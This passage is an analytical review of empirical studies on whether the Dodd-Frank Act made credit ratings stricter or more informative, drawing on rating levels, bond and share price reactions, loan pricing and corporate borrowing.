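Comparing each grade with a market-based estimate of the company's default risk would have been a more direct way to check whether the lower ratings were justified. Dimitrov and colleagues considered this but decided against it because nobody knows the correct default probability for a given grade, so a change could mean either more false warnings or a better match between grades and risks. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to the test they ran, because a rise in false warnings could also mean that raters had been too lenient before and had stopped.

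### How prices reacted

The price tests avoid this difficulty because they measure informativeness by what investors did. For bonds, Dimitrov and colleagues compared the average trade price on the last day the bond traded before an announcement with the average on the first day it traded afterward. They used only bonds that traded within five days on either side. For shares, they took the return over the three days around the announcement and subtracted the market's return.

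Bond prices fell by an average of 1.023% around a downgrade before the law and 0.654% after it. The average fall in share prices shrank from 2.461% to 1.248%, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Around an upgrade, bond prices rose by 0.300% before the law and 0.344% after it, and share prices rose by 0.062% before and 0.369% after. Neither difference is statistically significant.

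The median fall in bond prices around a downgrade barely changed, however, from 0.251% before the law to 0.246% after it. So bondholders reacted to a typical downgrade much as they had before, and the average fall was smaller because there were fewer very large ones, which one would expect after a financial crisis anyway. Share prices support the reputation hypothesis better, because the median fall shrank as well as the average, from 0.98% to 0.38%.

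Downgrades were also smaller after the law. In the bond sample, the average fell from 1.41 notches to 1.17. If prices react in proportion to the number of notches, the smaller downgrades account for nearly half of the difference in bond returns. They account for less of the difference in share returns, where the fall per notch still shrank by about 40%.

Dimitrov and colleagues also considered whether share prices were already so low after the crisis that bad news could hardly lower them further. They note that the S&P 500 averaged 1,225 before the law and 1,297 after it, with similar earnings-to-price ratios. This resolves the concern about valuations, but the earlier period still combines calm years with crisis years, and Jankowitsch and colleagues reach a different result when they separate the two.

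### The test by Fitch's market share

The Act covered every rater and every corporate bond from the same day, so there was no unaffected group to compare against. The closest substitute is to compare industries where the law should have had more effect with those where it should have had less. Dimitrov and colleagues sorted industries by Fitch's share of the ratings.

The idea comes from *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), which studied Fitch's growth from a minor firm into a serious competitor. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007, but its growth varied by industry. Between the two halves of the sample, its share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport.

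A low Fitch share is a proxy for a valuable reputation because competition reduces the future business that a good reputation brings. That future business is a rater's main reward for careful work, since defaults are rare and may come years later, so investors are slow to learn whether ratings were accurate.

Becker and Milbourn found that as Fitch's market share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted default less well. In one version of the test, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, and 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

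When Dimitrov and colleagues applied this to the Dodd-Frank Act, using only ratings from Moody's and S&P, nearly all of the effect turned up in the quarter of the sample with the lowest Fitch share:

| | Lowest quarter of Fitch share | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative-grade rating after the law | × 2.27 | × 0.91 (not significant) |
| Odds of a false warning after the law | × 8.21 | × 1.35 |
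| Average bond-price fall on a downgrade, before and after | 1.485%, 0.402% | 0.869%, 0.904% |
| Average share-price fall on a downgrade, before and after | 3.890%, 0.914% | 2.138%, 1.472% |

The study's best evidence is that the effect was concentrated in industries where Fitch was weak. The disciplining hypothesis predicts a larger effect where Fitch was strong, assuming ratings had been most inflated there. A general recovery would not obviously produce this pattern either.

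The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it, though. If the odds of a false warning rise by a factor of 8.21, a bond that had a 30% chance of one now has a 78% chance. A change that large should be easy to see, yet even in these industries, Moody's and S&P upgraded 225 of the bonds in the price sample after the law and downgraded only 148.

Dimitrov and colleagues also compared only eleven industries, so the quarter with the lowest Fitch share probably contains about three at a time. They measured that share again each year, so the industries in the quarter could change. The share was lowest in consumer durables, which includes cars, in 2006 and in business equipment, which includes computers, in 2012. Part of the contrast may therefore be between car makers before and during the crisis and computer makers after it. The standard errors account for correlation among one company's ratings,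 but not among the ratings of different companies in the same industry. With so few industries, the results probably look more certain than they are.

The regression for rating levels raises a further difficulty. Dimitrov and colleagues report that Moody's and S&P continued to give higher ratings after 2006 where Fitch's share was high, as the theory requires, but they don't print that result. The coefficient they do print suggests the opposite. Before the law, the odds of a worse rating were about 35% lower for a company in an industry where Fitch's share was low than for a comparable company elsewhere. This comparison is crude, because the industries may differ in ways the model doesn't capture. But if the low-share industries did start with more generous ratings, the disciplining hypothesis would also predict a larger correction there.

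### Whether the proxy measures reputation

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries that were unusual in some other way. They found no relation between its growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt. Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in industries where Fitch had a large share as in others, so Fitch had not moved into industries where default was hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn also predicted Fitch's later share of each industry from its 1995 share alone, so that later events in the industry could not affect the measure.

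In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) used the same measure of competition but controlled for bias from industry characteristics that researchers cannot observe. The relation between Fitch's share and ratings disappeared, and they concluded that competition does not lead to inflated ratings. If they are right, a low Fitch share doesn't show that Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect. The two groups of industries would still differ after 2010, but there would be no particular reason to attribute the difference to reputation.

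Evidence from other countries makes it more plausible that raters with more market power are stricter. In *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019) call the American findings inconclusive and study 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016. They found that when S&P's share of a region's ratings grew, stricter ratings tended to follow. They also studied Japan, where a local rater gained SEC recognition in 2007 and took business from the big American firms. Those firms' ratings of Japanese companies then became more generous than their ratings of companies elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region. These results don't show, however, that Fitch's share is a good measure of market power within American industries.

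When Moody's and S&P put a bond on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, the borrower often asks Fitch for a third rating to break the tie. A high Fitch share in an industry may therefore partly reflect how many of its bonds are rated near that line. The similarly titled *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on the Informational Content of Credit Ratings* reports that companies became less likely to seek a Fitch rating on new bonds after the law, especially when Moody's and S&P disagreed. The law may thus have changed the measure that Dimitrov and colleagues used to sort industries, since they kept updating it after 2010.

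### The 2001 recession and the moving start date

Dimitrov and colleagues repeated their tests around the 2001 recession to see whether any recession would produce the same results. They chose that one because Fitch was not yet a significant competitor in earlier recessions. They again found lower ratings after the recession than the model predicted, and more false warnings.

The two main findings on rating levels and errors are therefore not unique to the Dodd-Frank Act. That could be because raters were also under pressure after 2001, from Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and because standards had been tightening for a long time. But the link with Fitch's market share did not appear in the earlier period, nor did any change in how stock prices reacted to downgrades. Dimitrov and colleagues take this as evidence that the business cycle alone can't explain their results. It is decent evidence,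 but it makes their conclusion depend even more on the Fitch test, and the 2001 recession was much milder than the one that ended in 2009.

They also moved the start of the "after" period. The first version of the bill, in July 2009, contained little about raters. The December 2009 versions outlined the final provisions, and the SEC proposed its detailed rules in May 2011.

| Start of the "after" period | Odds of a worse rating | Odds of a false warning |
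|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | × 1.02 (not significant) | × 1.15 or so (not significant) |
| December 2009 | × 1.16 | × 1.42 |
| July 2010 | × 1.19 | × 1.84 |
| May 2011 | × 1.14 (not significant) | × 2.19 |

Dimitrov and colleagues interpret this as raters becoming more cautious as the law became more certain. The rise up to July 2010 fits that interpretation. But the estimate for false warnings kept growing after the law passed, when its liability provisions were no longer uncertain. This could be because raters responded slowly, or because their ratings fell further behind a continuing recovery.

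Dimitrov and colleagues also checked whether the effect arose because riskier companies had started to issue bonds. The results were similar when they restricted the sample to companies with ratings both before and after the law, so new issuers probably didn't produce the effect. This check can't rule out anything else that changed for all companies at once.

### A direct test of ranking

A rater that only lowers every bond's rating by one notch leaves the order of the bonds unchanged, so one can test discrimination separately from caution by looking only at the order. deHaan did this for non-financial companies from 2004 to 2013. The method is to order the bonds from worst-rated to best-rated and see how close the defaults are to the worst-rated end. If most of them are near that end, the ratings have separated risky bonds from safe ones.

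By this measure, ratings improved. They ranked bonds more accurately during the crisis (July 2007 to June 2009, by deHaan's dating) and after it than they had before. Missed dangers fell from 27.1% of defaults to none. Bonds that later defaulted also had lower average ratings in the run-up to default than such bonds did before the crisis, at least in the raw comparisons.

deHaan agrees with Dimitrov and colleagues that ratings were mostly lower than companies' characteristics would predict, but found fewer false warnings after the crisis, even with controls. Since a false warning is nearly the same thing as a speculative-grade rating, this is a strange combination. It probably comes from the controls again. The test of rating levels compares each company with itself over time, while the test of false warnings compares companies within an industry. That two careful studies can get opposite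 signs for false warnings suggests that the figure of 1.84 is fragile.

These results do not show that the Dodd-Frank Act improved ratings. The improvement began in 2007, three years before the law, and deHaan thinks public criticism and regulatory pressure were likely causes. The results were similar when the later period began with the Act. But all of these tests compare later ratings with those from before the crisis, so they would not detect a change if ratings were most accurate during the crisis and became somewhat less accurate after July 2010.

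## How investors and borrowers responded

According to Dimitrov and colleagues, bond and share prices fell less on a downgrade after the Dodd-Frank Act than before it, which suggests that ratings had become less informative. Jankowitsch and colleagues studied much the same market and found that, for a large group of companies, bond prices fell more after the Act than before. The two studies disagree partly because they use different earlier years for comparison. The fall in price after a downgrade is also only a rough measure of how much investors learned from it.

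### Three periods instead of two

Jankowitsch and colleagues collected 1,180 downgrades of American corporate bonds from January 2003 to May 2014: 371 before the crisis, 498 during it (December 2007 to 21 July 2010) and 311 after the Dodd-Frank Act. For each downgrade, they compared the bond's average price over the five days before with its average over the day of the downgrade and the five days after.

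They expected the law to improve ratings mainly for companies that are cheap to research, so they separated simple issuers from complex ones in three ways. The first counted financial companies as complex, the second counted companies with more lines of business than the median issuer, and the third counted companies that operated in more regions than the median issuer. By the last two measures, a simple company typically has one or two business or regional segments.

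| Average fall in bond price on a downgrade | Before the crisis | Crisis | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-financial (simple) | 0.53% | 0.96% | 0.83% |
| Financial (complex) | 0.51% | 1.63% | 0.30% |
| Few lines of business (simple) | 0.53% | 1.28% | 0.73% |
| Many lines of business (complex) | 0.46% | 2.33% | 0.10% |
| Few regions (simple) | 0.50% | 2.11% | 0.96% |
| Many regions (complex) | 0.52% | 1.43% | 0.31% |

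Before the crisis, bonds fell by about half a percent after a downgrade, whether the issuer was simple or complex. That was hardly more than the usual cost of trading a bond, about 0.4%. After the law, the fall for simple issuers was between 0.73% and 0.96%. For complex issuers it did not grow, and the averages shrank.

The published t-statistics allow a rough check of these changes if each downgrade is treated as independent. On that assumption, the rise for simple issuers is clearly larger than chance would explain only when simplicity is defined by region. The evidence for a difference between simple and complex issuers is stronger, but nearly half of that difference comes from the weaker reaction to complex issuers' downgrades.

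Jankowitsch and colleagues also ran regressions that compare each bond's return with that of bonds of similar rating and maturity, and control for the size of the downgrade, the company's assets and other characteristics. The reaction to downgrades of simple issuers grew by 0.71 to 1.11 percentage points more than the reaction to downgrades of complex issuers, and the reaction for complex issuers did not change significantly.

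The contrast is larger in share prices, at 1.8 to 2.5 points, but much of it comes from complex issuers. The summed coefficients imply that the fall in share prices grew by 0.2, 0.9 or 1.7 points for simple issuers, depending on the measure of complexity, and shrank by 0.8 to 1.6 points for complex issuers. None of the estimates for complex issuers is statistically significant. Across all companies, share prices reacted about as much after the law as before the crisis.

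The complex group may also have changed. After the law, the average downgraded bond came from a company with $707 billion in assets, up from $146 billion before the crisis. Few companies other than the largest banks are that big. Many analysts follow these banks closely, so investors may have reacted little to their downgrades because they already knew the bad news. The regressions control for assets, but that may not fully account for how much investors already knew.

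### Yields as a second measure

Downgrades are fairly rare, so Jankowitsch and colleagues also used yield spreads, the extra yield that a company's bond pays over a government bond. If a wide spread reliably predicts a downgrade, investors already knew about the trouble and the downgrade adds little information. Before the crisis, when a spread was one percentage point wider, the chance of a downgrade in the following month was 4.3 percentage points higher. After the law, this link weakened by 1.7 to 2.8 points for simple issuers, which suggests that their downgrades gave investors more new information.

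The link hardly changed for companies with many lines of business or regions. It weakened by 1.6 points for financial companies and by 1.7 points for non-financial ones. The researchers treat these last two results differently because only the non-financial one is statistically significant, but estimates this close are poor evidence that ratings of banks and of other companies changed differently.

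In another test, of 2,858 newly issued bonds, each notch lower in rating went with about 0.25 percentage points of extra yield before the crisis. After the law, the extra yield per notch rose by about 0.10 points, which could mean that buyers were giving ratings more attention. The increase was about 0.11 points for simple issuers and 0.07 for complex ones. The evidence is again stronger for the overall rise than for a difference between the two groups.

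### Who held the bonds

After the Dodd-Frank Act, insurers kept using ratings to calculate their capital charges, and mutual funds to check which bonds their mandates allowed. The Opp, Opp and Harris model therefore predicts a smaller improvement for the bonds these investors hold.

Jankowitsch and colleagues split the downgraded bonds at the median share held by insurers and mutual funds. These investors owned 54% of the average bond in the upper half and 24% in the lower half. In the lower half, the reaction to downgrades grew by 0.87 to 1.60 points more for simple issuers than for complex ones. In the upper half, the difference was only 0.27 to 0.38 points and not significant. These results may mean that the threat of lawsuits did little to improve ratings unless the regulatory reward also fell.

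But Jankowitsch and colleagues' own coefficients make the result less clear. For simple issuers in the upper half, the reaction still grew by an estimated 0.8 to 0.9 points, compared with 0.9 to 1.6 in the lower half. So the two halves differ partly in how investors reacted to complex issuers, which the theory doesn't explain. The researchers also caution that they could not identify the other owners. Some were probably banks, which did lose the reward under a rule issued in August 2012, and others may have been foreign institutions that American rules never covered.

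### The dispute over the baseline

Dimitrov and colleagues' pre-Dodd-Frank period runs from January 2006 to 21 July 2010. About 32 of those 55 months fall within the crisis as Jankowitsch and colleagues date it. Prices reacted most strongly to downgrades during the crisis, so reactions in almost any later period will look weak by comparison.

Dimitrov and colleagues left out financial companies, so their figures are closest to those for non-financial companies in the other study:

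| Average fall in bond price on a downgrade, non-financial companies | Dimitrov and colleagues | Jankowitsch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | Not separated | 0.53% |
| Crisis | Not separated | 0.96% |
| Whole period before the law | 1.02% | Between 0.53% and 0.96% |
| After the law | 0.65% | 0.83% |

If Jankowitsch and colleagues had merged their first two periods, the average would have been between 0.53% and 0.96%, depending on the share of downgrades that came from the crisis. With a share of about 70%, it would have equalled the 0.83% after the law, and they would have found no increase. Their result therefore depends heavily on the baseline. But merging the periods could produce a drop of at most 0.13 points, and Dimitrov and colleagues found one of 0.37, so the baseline can't be the only reason the two studies differ.

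A likely explanation for the different results is how the studies treated companies close to default. Jankowitsch and colleagues excluded downgrades to CCC- or lower, while Dimitrov and colleagues excluded only ratings of D. A nearly bankrupt company's bonds can lose much of their value in a few days, and a crisis produces many such companies. This explanation would fit the earlier finding that the average fall in bond prices shrank after the law while the median barely changed. The studies also end two years apart and measure prices over slightly different days.

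Starting the "after" period earlier, in 2009, did not significantly change Dimitrov and colleagues' price results, but the samples were small and the baseline still included the worst months of the crisis.

The longer baseline can show whether downgrades moved prices less after July 2010 than in the four and a half years before, but not why, because the recovery and the law came at the same time. A baseline from before the crisis controls better for the business cycle, since it compares two periods of economic growth. But that comparison also includes the effects of everything that happened to raters between 2007 and 2010, including the mortgage scandal, two investigations and new SEC rules. deHaan dates the improvement in ratings to 2007. If downgrades moved prices more after the Dodd-Frank Act than in 2003–2007, that is therefore weak evidence that the Act improved anything, though it counts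 against the claim that the Act left ratings less informative than they had normally been.

### What a price reaction can measure

A bond's price should move only on news, so its reaction to a downgrade depends on what investors expected as well as on what the rater found. Suppose a bond will be worth 100 if it keeps its rating and 97 if the rater lowers it. If investors see a one-in-three chance of a downgrade, the bond trades at 99 and loses 2 when the downgrade comes. If they see a four-in-five chance, it trades at 97.60 and loses only 0.60, even though the rater may have done the same research in both cases.

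A smaller reaction can therefore mean that the rater was slow and investors had already worked out the problem. It can also mean that the rater had become more predictable, for example by publishing its methods. Downgrades that follow a company's own bad news also move prices less, and they made up a larger share of downgrades after 2010. But Jankowitsch and colleagues got similar results when they excluded downgrades within five days of an earnings announcement, so this shift probably doesn't explain their findings.

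Prices can also fall on a downgrade that contains no news, because a drop below investment grade forces some investors to sell. Forced selling should have declined as regulators removed ratings from their rules, so bond prices would have reacted less to such downgrades even if raters knew as much as before. Jankowitsch and colleagues repeated their test without downgrades that crossed the investment-grade line, and their results held up. Dimitrov and colleagues include those downgrades in their averages.

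Share prices are less exposed to forced selling by bondholders, but shareholders may welcome the reason a company loses its rating, such as a plan to borrow heavily and pay them the money.

Even a clean measure of news would show only that investors believed the rater. Later defaults would show whether they were right to. Studies of downgrades also leave out withheld upgrades and lower first ratings, which probably account for most of the caution after the law. The test on new bonds does cover first ratings. In that test, investors seem to have given each notch more weight after the law, which one would not expect if raters had been giving low ratings indiscriminately.

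### S&P against a rater that investors pay

Another way to account for the business cycle is to compare two raters' grades for the same company at the same time. In *Essays in Empirical Corporate Finance*, Toscano (2017) compared S&P's grades from 2005 to 2014 with those of Egan-Jones, a smaller rater paid by investors. Toscano interprets the law's effect as mostly favourable. The *Journal of Corporate Finance* published a later version of the study in 2020.

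After Dodd-Frank, S&P and Egan-Jones both gave lower grades than a company's size, profits and debt would predict, and both gave more false warnings. S&P became stricter by about a quarter of a notch relative to Egan-Jones. The shift was about half a notch larger for companies that issued more bonds than their industry's average. These companies pay S&P the most in fees, so Toscano concludes that S&P had been favouring them and stopped.

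Toscano also measured how far the market anticipated downgrades, using the share of the rise in a bond's yield spread around a downgrade that came before the announcement. Before the law, this share was 14 percentage points higher for S&P's downgrades from investment to speculative grade than for its other downgrades. Afterwards it was 13 points lower. Companies most want to delay these downgrades, so S&P seems to have stopped holding back bad news. For Egan-Jones, the change was in the opposite direction.

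The price reactions support the same conclusion. The average fall in bond prices around an S&P downgrade grew from 0.013% before the law to 0.42% after it, while the fall around an Egan-Jones downgrade shrank from about 1.65% to almost zero. This contradicts Dimitrov and colleagues, and the baseline can't explain why, since Toscano also counts the crisis as "before". The reason is probably Toscano's measure, which compares prices with those of two months earlier and doesn't subtract the movement of the market. Much else could have moved prices in that time. An average reaction of 0.013% in a period that includes 2008 is hard to believe when both other studies found reactions of between 0.5% and 2%.

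Comparing the two raters' grades is more useful, because a recovery should affect both raters' views of the same company. This comparison is some of the better evidence that S&P became stricter. But the Act also covered Egan-Jones, which the SEC had recognized since December 2007, so the comparison still lacks a rater that was exempt from the law.

Another chapter of the dissertation finds that Egan-Jones tends to change its ratings before S&P does. In a recovery, Egan-Jones would upgrade companies first, and S&P would look stricter for a while even if its standards hadn't changed. Toscano found the same gap after controlling for the state of the economy, but those controls don't directly address the difference in timing.

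Toscano also checked 2002, when Enron's collapse had damaged the raters' reputation but Congress had not yet imposed anything like the 2010 penalties. S&P was about a third of a notch more generous relative to Egan-Jones that year, so a damaged reputation alone did not seem to make it strict. But Dimitrov and colleagues found lower ratings after the 2001 recession. The two results are compatible only if Egan-Jones tightened more than S&P did, or if the difference in methods matters more than Toscano or Dimitrov and colleagues allow.

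*Francesca Toscano's article accepted for publication in corporate finance journal*, the Mike Ilitch School of Business's summary of the published article, reports that S&P's ratings became more accurate relative to Egan-Jones's, based on a drop in the likelihood of large rating changes and reversals. Those are really measures of stability, and a rater can avoid reversals by being slow to change its ratings.

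A more recent comparison does support the ranking of the two firms. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) found S&P's ratings both stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's. They also found that Fitch's ratings, which borrowers pay for too, were less strict than Egan-Jones's and no more accurate. The S&P result may therefore not hold for every rater that borrowers pay.

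### Better ratings that lenders used less

deHaan separated two things that price tests run together, namely how well ratings predicted default and how much lenders relied on them. The improvement in how ratings ranked bonds by risk was large, from a score of 0.78 before the crisis to 0.92 after it, where a perfect ordering scores close to 1.

Lenders nevertheless relied on ratings less. deHaan studied 4,022 loans to companies that had borrowed both before July 2007 and after June 2009, and found that a company's rating predicted its interest rate less well after the crisis. Some loan contracts automatically adjust the interest rate when the borrower's condition changes, as measured by a credit rating or something else, such as a ratio from the accounts. Among 1,364 such loans, fewer used a rating after the crisis. A standard bankruptcy score based on company accounts predicted interest rates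 at least as well as before, so lenders had not lost faith in public information generally.

In deHaan's preferred explanation, the failure of mortgage ratings made lenders distrust corporate ratings too, even though the corporate ratings' own performance didn't justify it. Both kinds of rating carry the same brand names and use the same letter grades. Reliance on Fitch's ratings fell less than reliance on S&P's and Moody's, and Fitch was also blamed much less for the crisis.

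The price reactions that Dimitrov and colleagues found may also have been weaker because the raters' reputation had already suffered, so investors paid less attention to good ratings.

The timing fits deHaan's explanation slightly better. Interest rates on loans began to follow ratings more closely again from July 2011, even though the legal threat was as strong as ever. But distrust left over from the mortgage scandal doesn't easily explain why the price effect in Dimitrov and colleagues appeared only in industries where Fitch was weak. Investors had no obvious reason to distrust S&P and Moody's more in those industries. deHaan's "after" period also starts a year before the law, so the loan evidence is more informative about the crisis than about the Act.

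The loan results seem to contradict the test on new bonds, where each rating notch came to matter more. Part of the reason may be that banks can ask borrowers for private information and so depend less on ratings than bond investors do. But the two studies also use different measures. Jankowitsch and colleagues use the yield spread in percentage points, while deHaan uses its logarithm, which measures proportional differences.

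In a hypothetical example, a strong company pays a spread of 1 percentage point before the crisis and 2 after it, while a weak company pays 2 before and 3.5 after. The gap widens from 1 point to 1.5, so ratings appear to matter more. But the weak company now pays only 1.75 times as much as the strong one, down from twice as much, so by that measure ratings appear to matter less. If investors simply wanted more compensation for each unit of risk after the crisis, the gap in points would widen even if ratings were no more informative. The test on new bonds is therefore weaker evidence of better ratings than it first appears.

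### Companies that borrowed less

A company that expects harsher ratings can protect itself by borrowing less. Sharma, Adhikari and colleagues tested this in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (*Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*, 2022) by comparing low-rated companies, for which a further downgrade would be especially costly, with similar companies that had no rating.

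The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change among rated companies after the law with the change among unrated ones. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the recovery. Unrated companies have no rating to lose, so the law's pressure on raters should not affect them directly. That makes them a plausible control group, which research on the ratings themselves lacks.

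Sharma and colleagues found that low-rated companies significantly reduced both their borrowing and their investment compared with unrated ones. They report that neither the supply of credit nor the financial crisis explains this. However, the result depends on how similar the two groups are. Unrated companies mostly can't sell bonds to the public and depend on banks, and bond markets and bank lending may recover at different rates.

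The interpretation also depends on the study this section began with, because Sharma and colleagues cite Dimitrov and colleagues for their premise that the Act raised the risk of a downgrade whatever a company's credit quality. If raters were instead correcting grades that had been too generous, some of these companies may have been borrowing too much, and borrowing less would be closer to what Congress wanted. Their study shows that companies acted as if a downgrade had become more likely or more costly, but not whether the downgrades they feared would have been mistakes.

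Toscano found a similar response among companies whose rating ends in a plus or a minus, which are often close to a change of grade and tend to borrow less for that reason. After the law, companies with a minus from S&P cut their borrowing more than before, while Egan-Jones's ratings had less influence. Companies evidently cared about S&P's ratings, which the market watched.

### Fewer appeals to a third rater

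Borrowers near the investment-grade line have another defence, which is to get a third rating from Fitch as a tie-breaker. Many investors follow rules that count the lower grade when a bond has two ratings and the middle one when it has three. A third rating can therefore lift a bond to investment grade but can't reduce the grade that counts.

Huang, Svec and Wu (2021), in *The Game Changer*, confirmed that companies sought fewer third ratings near the line after the law. They also found that, when S&P and Moody's disagreed, the third rating had a much weaker effect on the bond's credit spread. They see this as a success for the law because it curbed the strategic use of extra ratings.

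That is plausible if the third rating's main purpose was to satisfy regulations. Once fewer rules depended on the investment-grade label, companies had less reason to pay for a third rating and investors had less reason to reward one. This fits the idea that reducing the regulatory reward made a difference. But the Act also increased the penalties for generous ratings, so companies may have stopped using Fitch because they expected it to be stricter. In that case, a company with an undeservedly low grade from one rater would have lost a useful way to challenge it.

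### Who bears the cost of a false warning

Borrowers bear the most direct cost. Jankowitsch and colleagues estimate that, for new bonds, a rating one notch lower was associated with about 0.25 percentage points of extra yield before the crisis and 0.36 after the law. On a $500 million bond, that is about $1.3 million a year before the crisis and $1.8 million after the law. These figures probably overstate the cost of a rating that is one notch too low by mistake, because lower-rated bonds usually carry real risks that investors can see for themselves.

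Investors who buy the new bond receive what the borrower overpays, and they do well if the company stays solvent. Much of the cost of a false warning is therefore a transfer from borrowers to investors, and the rater has little reason to take it into account. Investors who hold the company's older bonds lose if they sell after an unwarranted downgrade, and those who have to sell lose the most.

Forgone investment is a different kind of cost, because nobody receives the money. If a company gives up a profitable factory to protect its rating, its owners lose the profit, and the workers and suppliers it would have paid lose income. If Sharma and colleagues' results are right and the companies were sound, this may be the largest cost of an over-cautious rater. It would not appear in any count of false warnings, because a company that cuts its borrowing in time may never receive a warning.

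## What raters based their ratings on after 2010

Grades and prices show what raters concluded, but not how they reached those conclusions. A rater under legal threat might check a company's figures more thoroughly and rely on them more because they are informative. Or it might rely on them more because they are easy to defend in court, and discard judgements that were sound but hard to prove. Its ratings would follow the published accounts more closely in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence, mainly how well the ratings predict default.

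### From accounts to a grade

Analysts start with a company's accounts and correct them. Accounting rules at the time let a retailer leave many of its shop leases off its balance sheet, even though its rent commitments were much like debt. Moody's analysts added them back. Kraft (2011), in *Rating Agency Adjustments to GAAP Financial Statements and Their Effect on Ratings*, found that corrections for off-balance-sheet financing raised the median company's leverage ratio by 14%.

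Researchers call these corrections hard adjustments. Analysts also make soft adjustments, which change the grade to account for things that no ratio captures. *Credit Rating Adjustments Prior to Default and Recovery Rates* (Bonsall, Koharki and colleagues, 2017) gives managerial ability, governance and internal controls as examples. Raters don't publish a list of their soft adjustments, so researchers usually estimate them from the gap between the actual grade and the one a model predicts from financial data. That gap also includes the model's errors.

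A soft adjustment may reflect real knowledge, some of it from a company's confidential plans, or it may hide a favour to a client. Either way, it is hard to defend in a lawsuit. Under Section 933(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act, courts consider whether the rater reasonably investigated the facts behind its rating, and an analyst can document a debt figure more easily than an impression of the chief executive. Ainsworth, Huang and Svec argue in *The Causes and Consequences of Split Credit Ratings* that raters therefore came to prefer "verifiable and defendable" information.

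### A closer fit with the accounts

Several studies found the shift this argument predicts. Ahmed, Wang and Xu (2024) report in *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act* that companies' financial fundamentals explained their ratings significantly better after the law. In *Estimating Unobserved Soft Adjustment in Credit Rating Models*, Gu, Jiang and Yang (2023) studied Moody's initial ratings from 2000 to 2016 and found that soft adjustments became significantly smaller. According to *Do Rating Agencies Apply Standards Consistently?*, companies with the same grade had more similar finances after the law than before it.

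But ratings can fit companies' accounts more closely because they have become better or because they have become worse. Suppose the accounts of 100 companies all point to BBB-, but 20 of the companies have weak managers and deserve BB. Skilled analysts correctly mark down 15 of the 20 and wrongly mark down 5 others, so they make 10 mistakes. If the rater ignores their judgement and gives all 100 companies BBB-, its ratings fit the accounts perfectly, but it makes 20 mistakes. Now suppose instead that the analysts had spotted none of the weak companies and had raised 30 sound ones to BBB to please them. Ignoring their judgement would then produce the same perfect fit, but cut the mistakes from 50 to 20.

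Ahmed and colleagues' result on defaults is therefore more important than their result on fit. They found that ratings predicted defaults better after the law, and that greater reliance on fundamentals explained at least part of the improvement. This is the best evidence that raters were doing better work, or at least that much of the judgement they gave up was not worth keeping.

The improvement that deHaan found began in 2007, though, so someone comparing the years before and after July 2010 could mistakenly credit the law with it. A model that links grades to accounts and share prices could also fit better after the law without any change in the raters' methods. Raters try to keep grades stable, so such a model should fit worse in 2008 and 2009 than in the calmer years after the law.

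### More evidence before an upgrade

*The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022), a working paper listed by the Kenan Institute at the University of North Carolina, measures how much evidence raters wanted before upgrading a company. It counts the quarters in which the company's financial statements implied an upgrade before the rater granted one. Raters waited for more of these quarters after the law, and the increase was concentrated in industries with a high risk of litigation. This pattern is some of the better evidence that the legal threat mattered, because the economic recovery and the SEC's coming rules affected other industries too.

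These later upgrades were less likely to end in a reversal or a default. A stricter standard would produce the same result even if the raters' analysis had not improved. Suppose one quarter's figures are favourable for 80% of the companies that deserve an upgrade and 20% of those that don't, and that quarters are independent. A rater that requires two favourable quarters in a row upgrades 64% of the deserving companies and 4% of the others, while requiring three lowers those shares to 51% and 0.8%. The upgrades become more reliable, but more deserving companies have to wait, and a count of reversals and defaults after upgrades doesn't include those companies. In reality, one quarter's results resemble the last, so an extra quarter adds less information than this example implies.

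The law had little effect on downgrades. Raters seem to have asked for more evidence only where a mistake could get them sued. If they had become more careful in general, they would probably have wanted more evidence before moving a rating in either direction, and they should have needed less evidence for a downgrade if they had been downgrading sound companies to protect themselves. This pattern agrees with the earlier sign that most of the caution after 2010 came from withheld upgrades and lower first ratings.

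Upgrades also became more informative for share prices in industries where the rater's reputation was relatively high, according to the working paper. Dimitrov and colleagues had expected that a frightened rater might take extra care over upgrades, so this result is consistent with both fear and diligence.

### Waiting for bad news to become public

Ali, Kyung and Li found that the timing of downgrades did change, with more of them following earnings announcements. Their *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act*, on Oxford Law Blogs, explains why ending the raters' fair-disclosure exemption would mainly affect bad news. The change made it less clear whether companies could still share private information with raters, so a manager might keep sharing good news but hold back bad news for a while, hoping that later results would bury it. The threat of lawsuits gave raters more reason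 to insist on hearing bad news, but the companies were still paying them. Ali, Kyung and Li conclude that downgrades probably became less timely, the opposite of what Congress wanted.

Other research makes this less certain. Ainsworth and colleagues cite Bonsall and Miller (2017), who found that the law did not affect raters' access to private information. They also cite Ahn, Bonsall and Van Buskirk (2019), who found that companies are less optimistic when they communicate privately with raters, which is hard to reconcile with managers hiding bad news.

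Another possible explanation is that raters still had private doubts but waited for a published figure that would justify a downgrade. Waiting would fit a general preference for verifiable evidence, but it would be an odd way to avoid lawsuits because the rating would stay too high in the meantime. Ederington, Goh and colleagues (2019) found in *Are Bond Ratings Informative?* that share prices stopped reacting significantly to rating changes after the exemption ended, though bond prices still reacted. That would follow from either explanation.

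### Why raters disagreed more often

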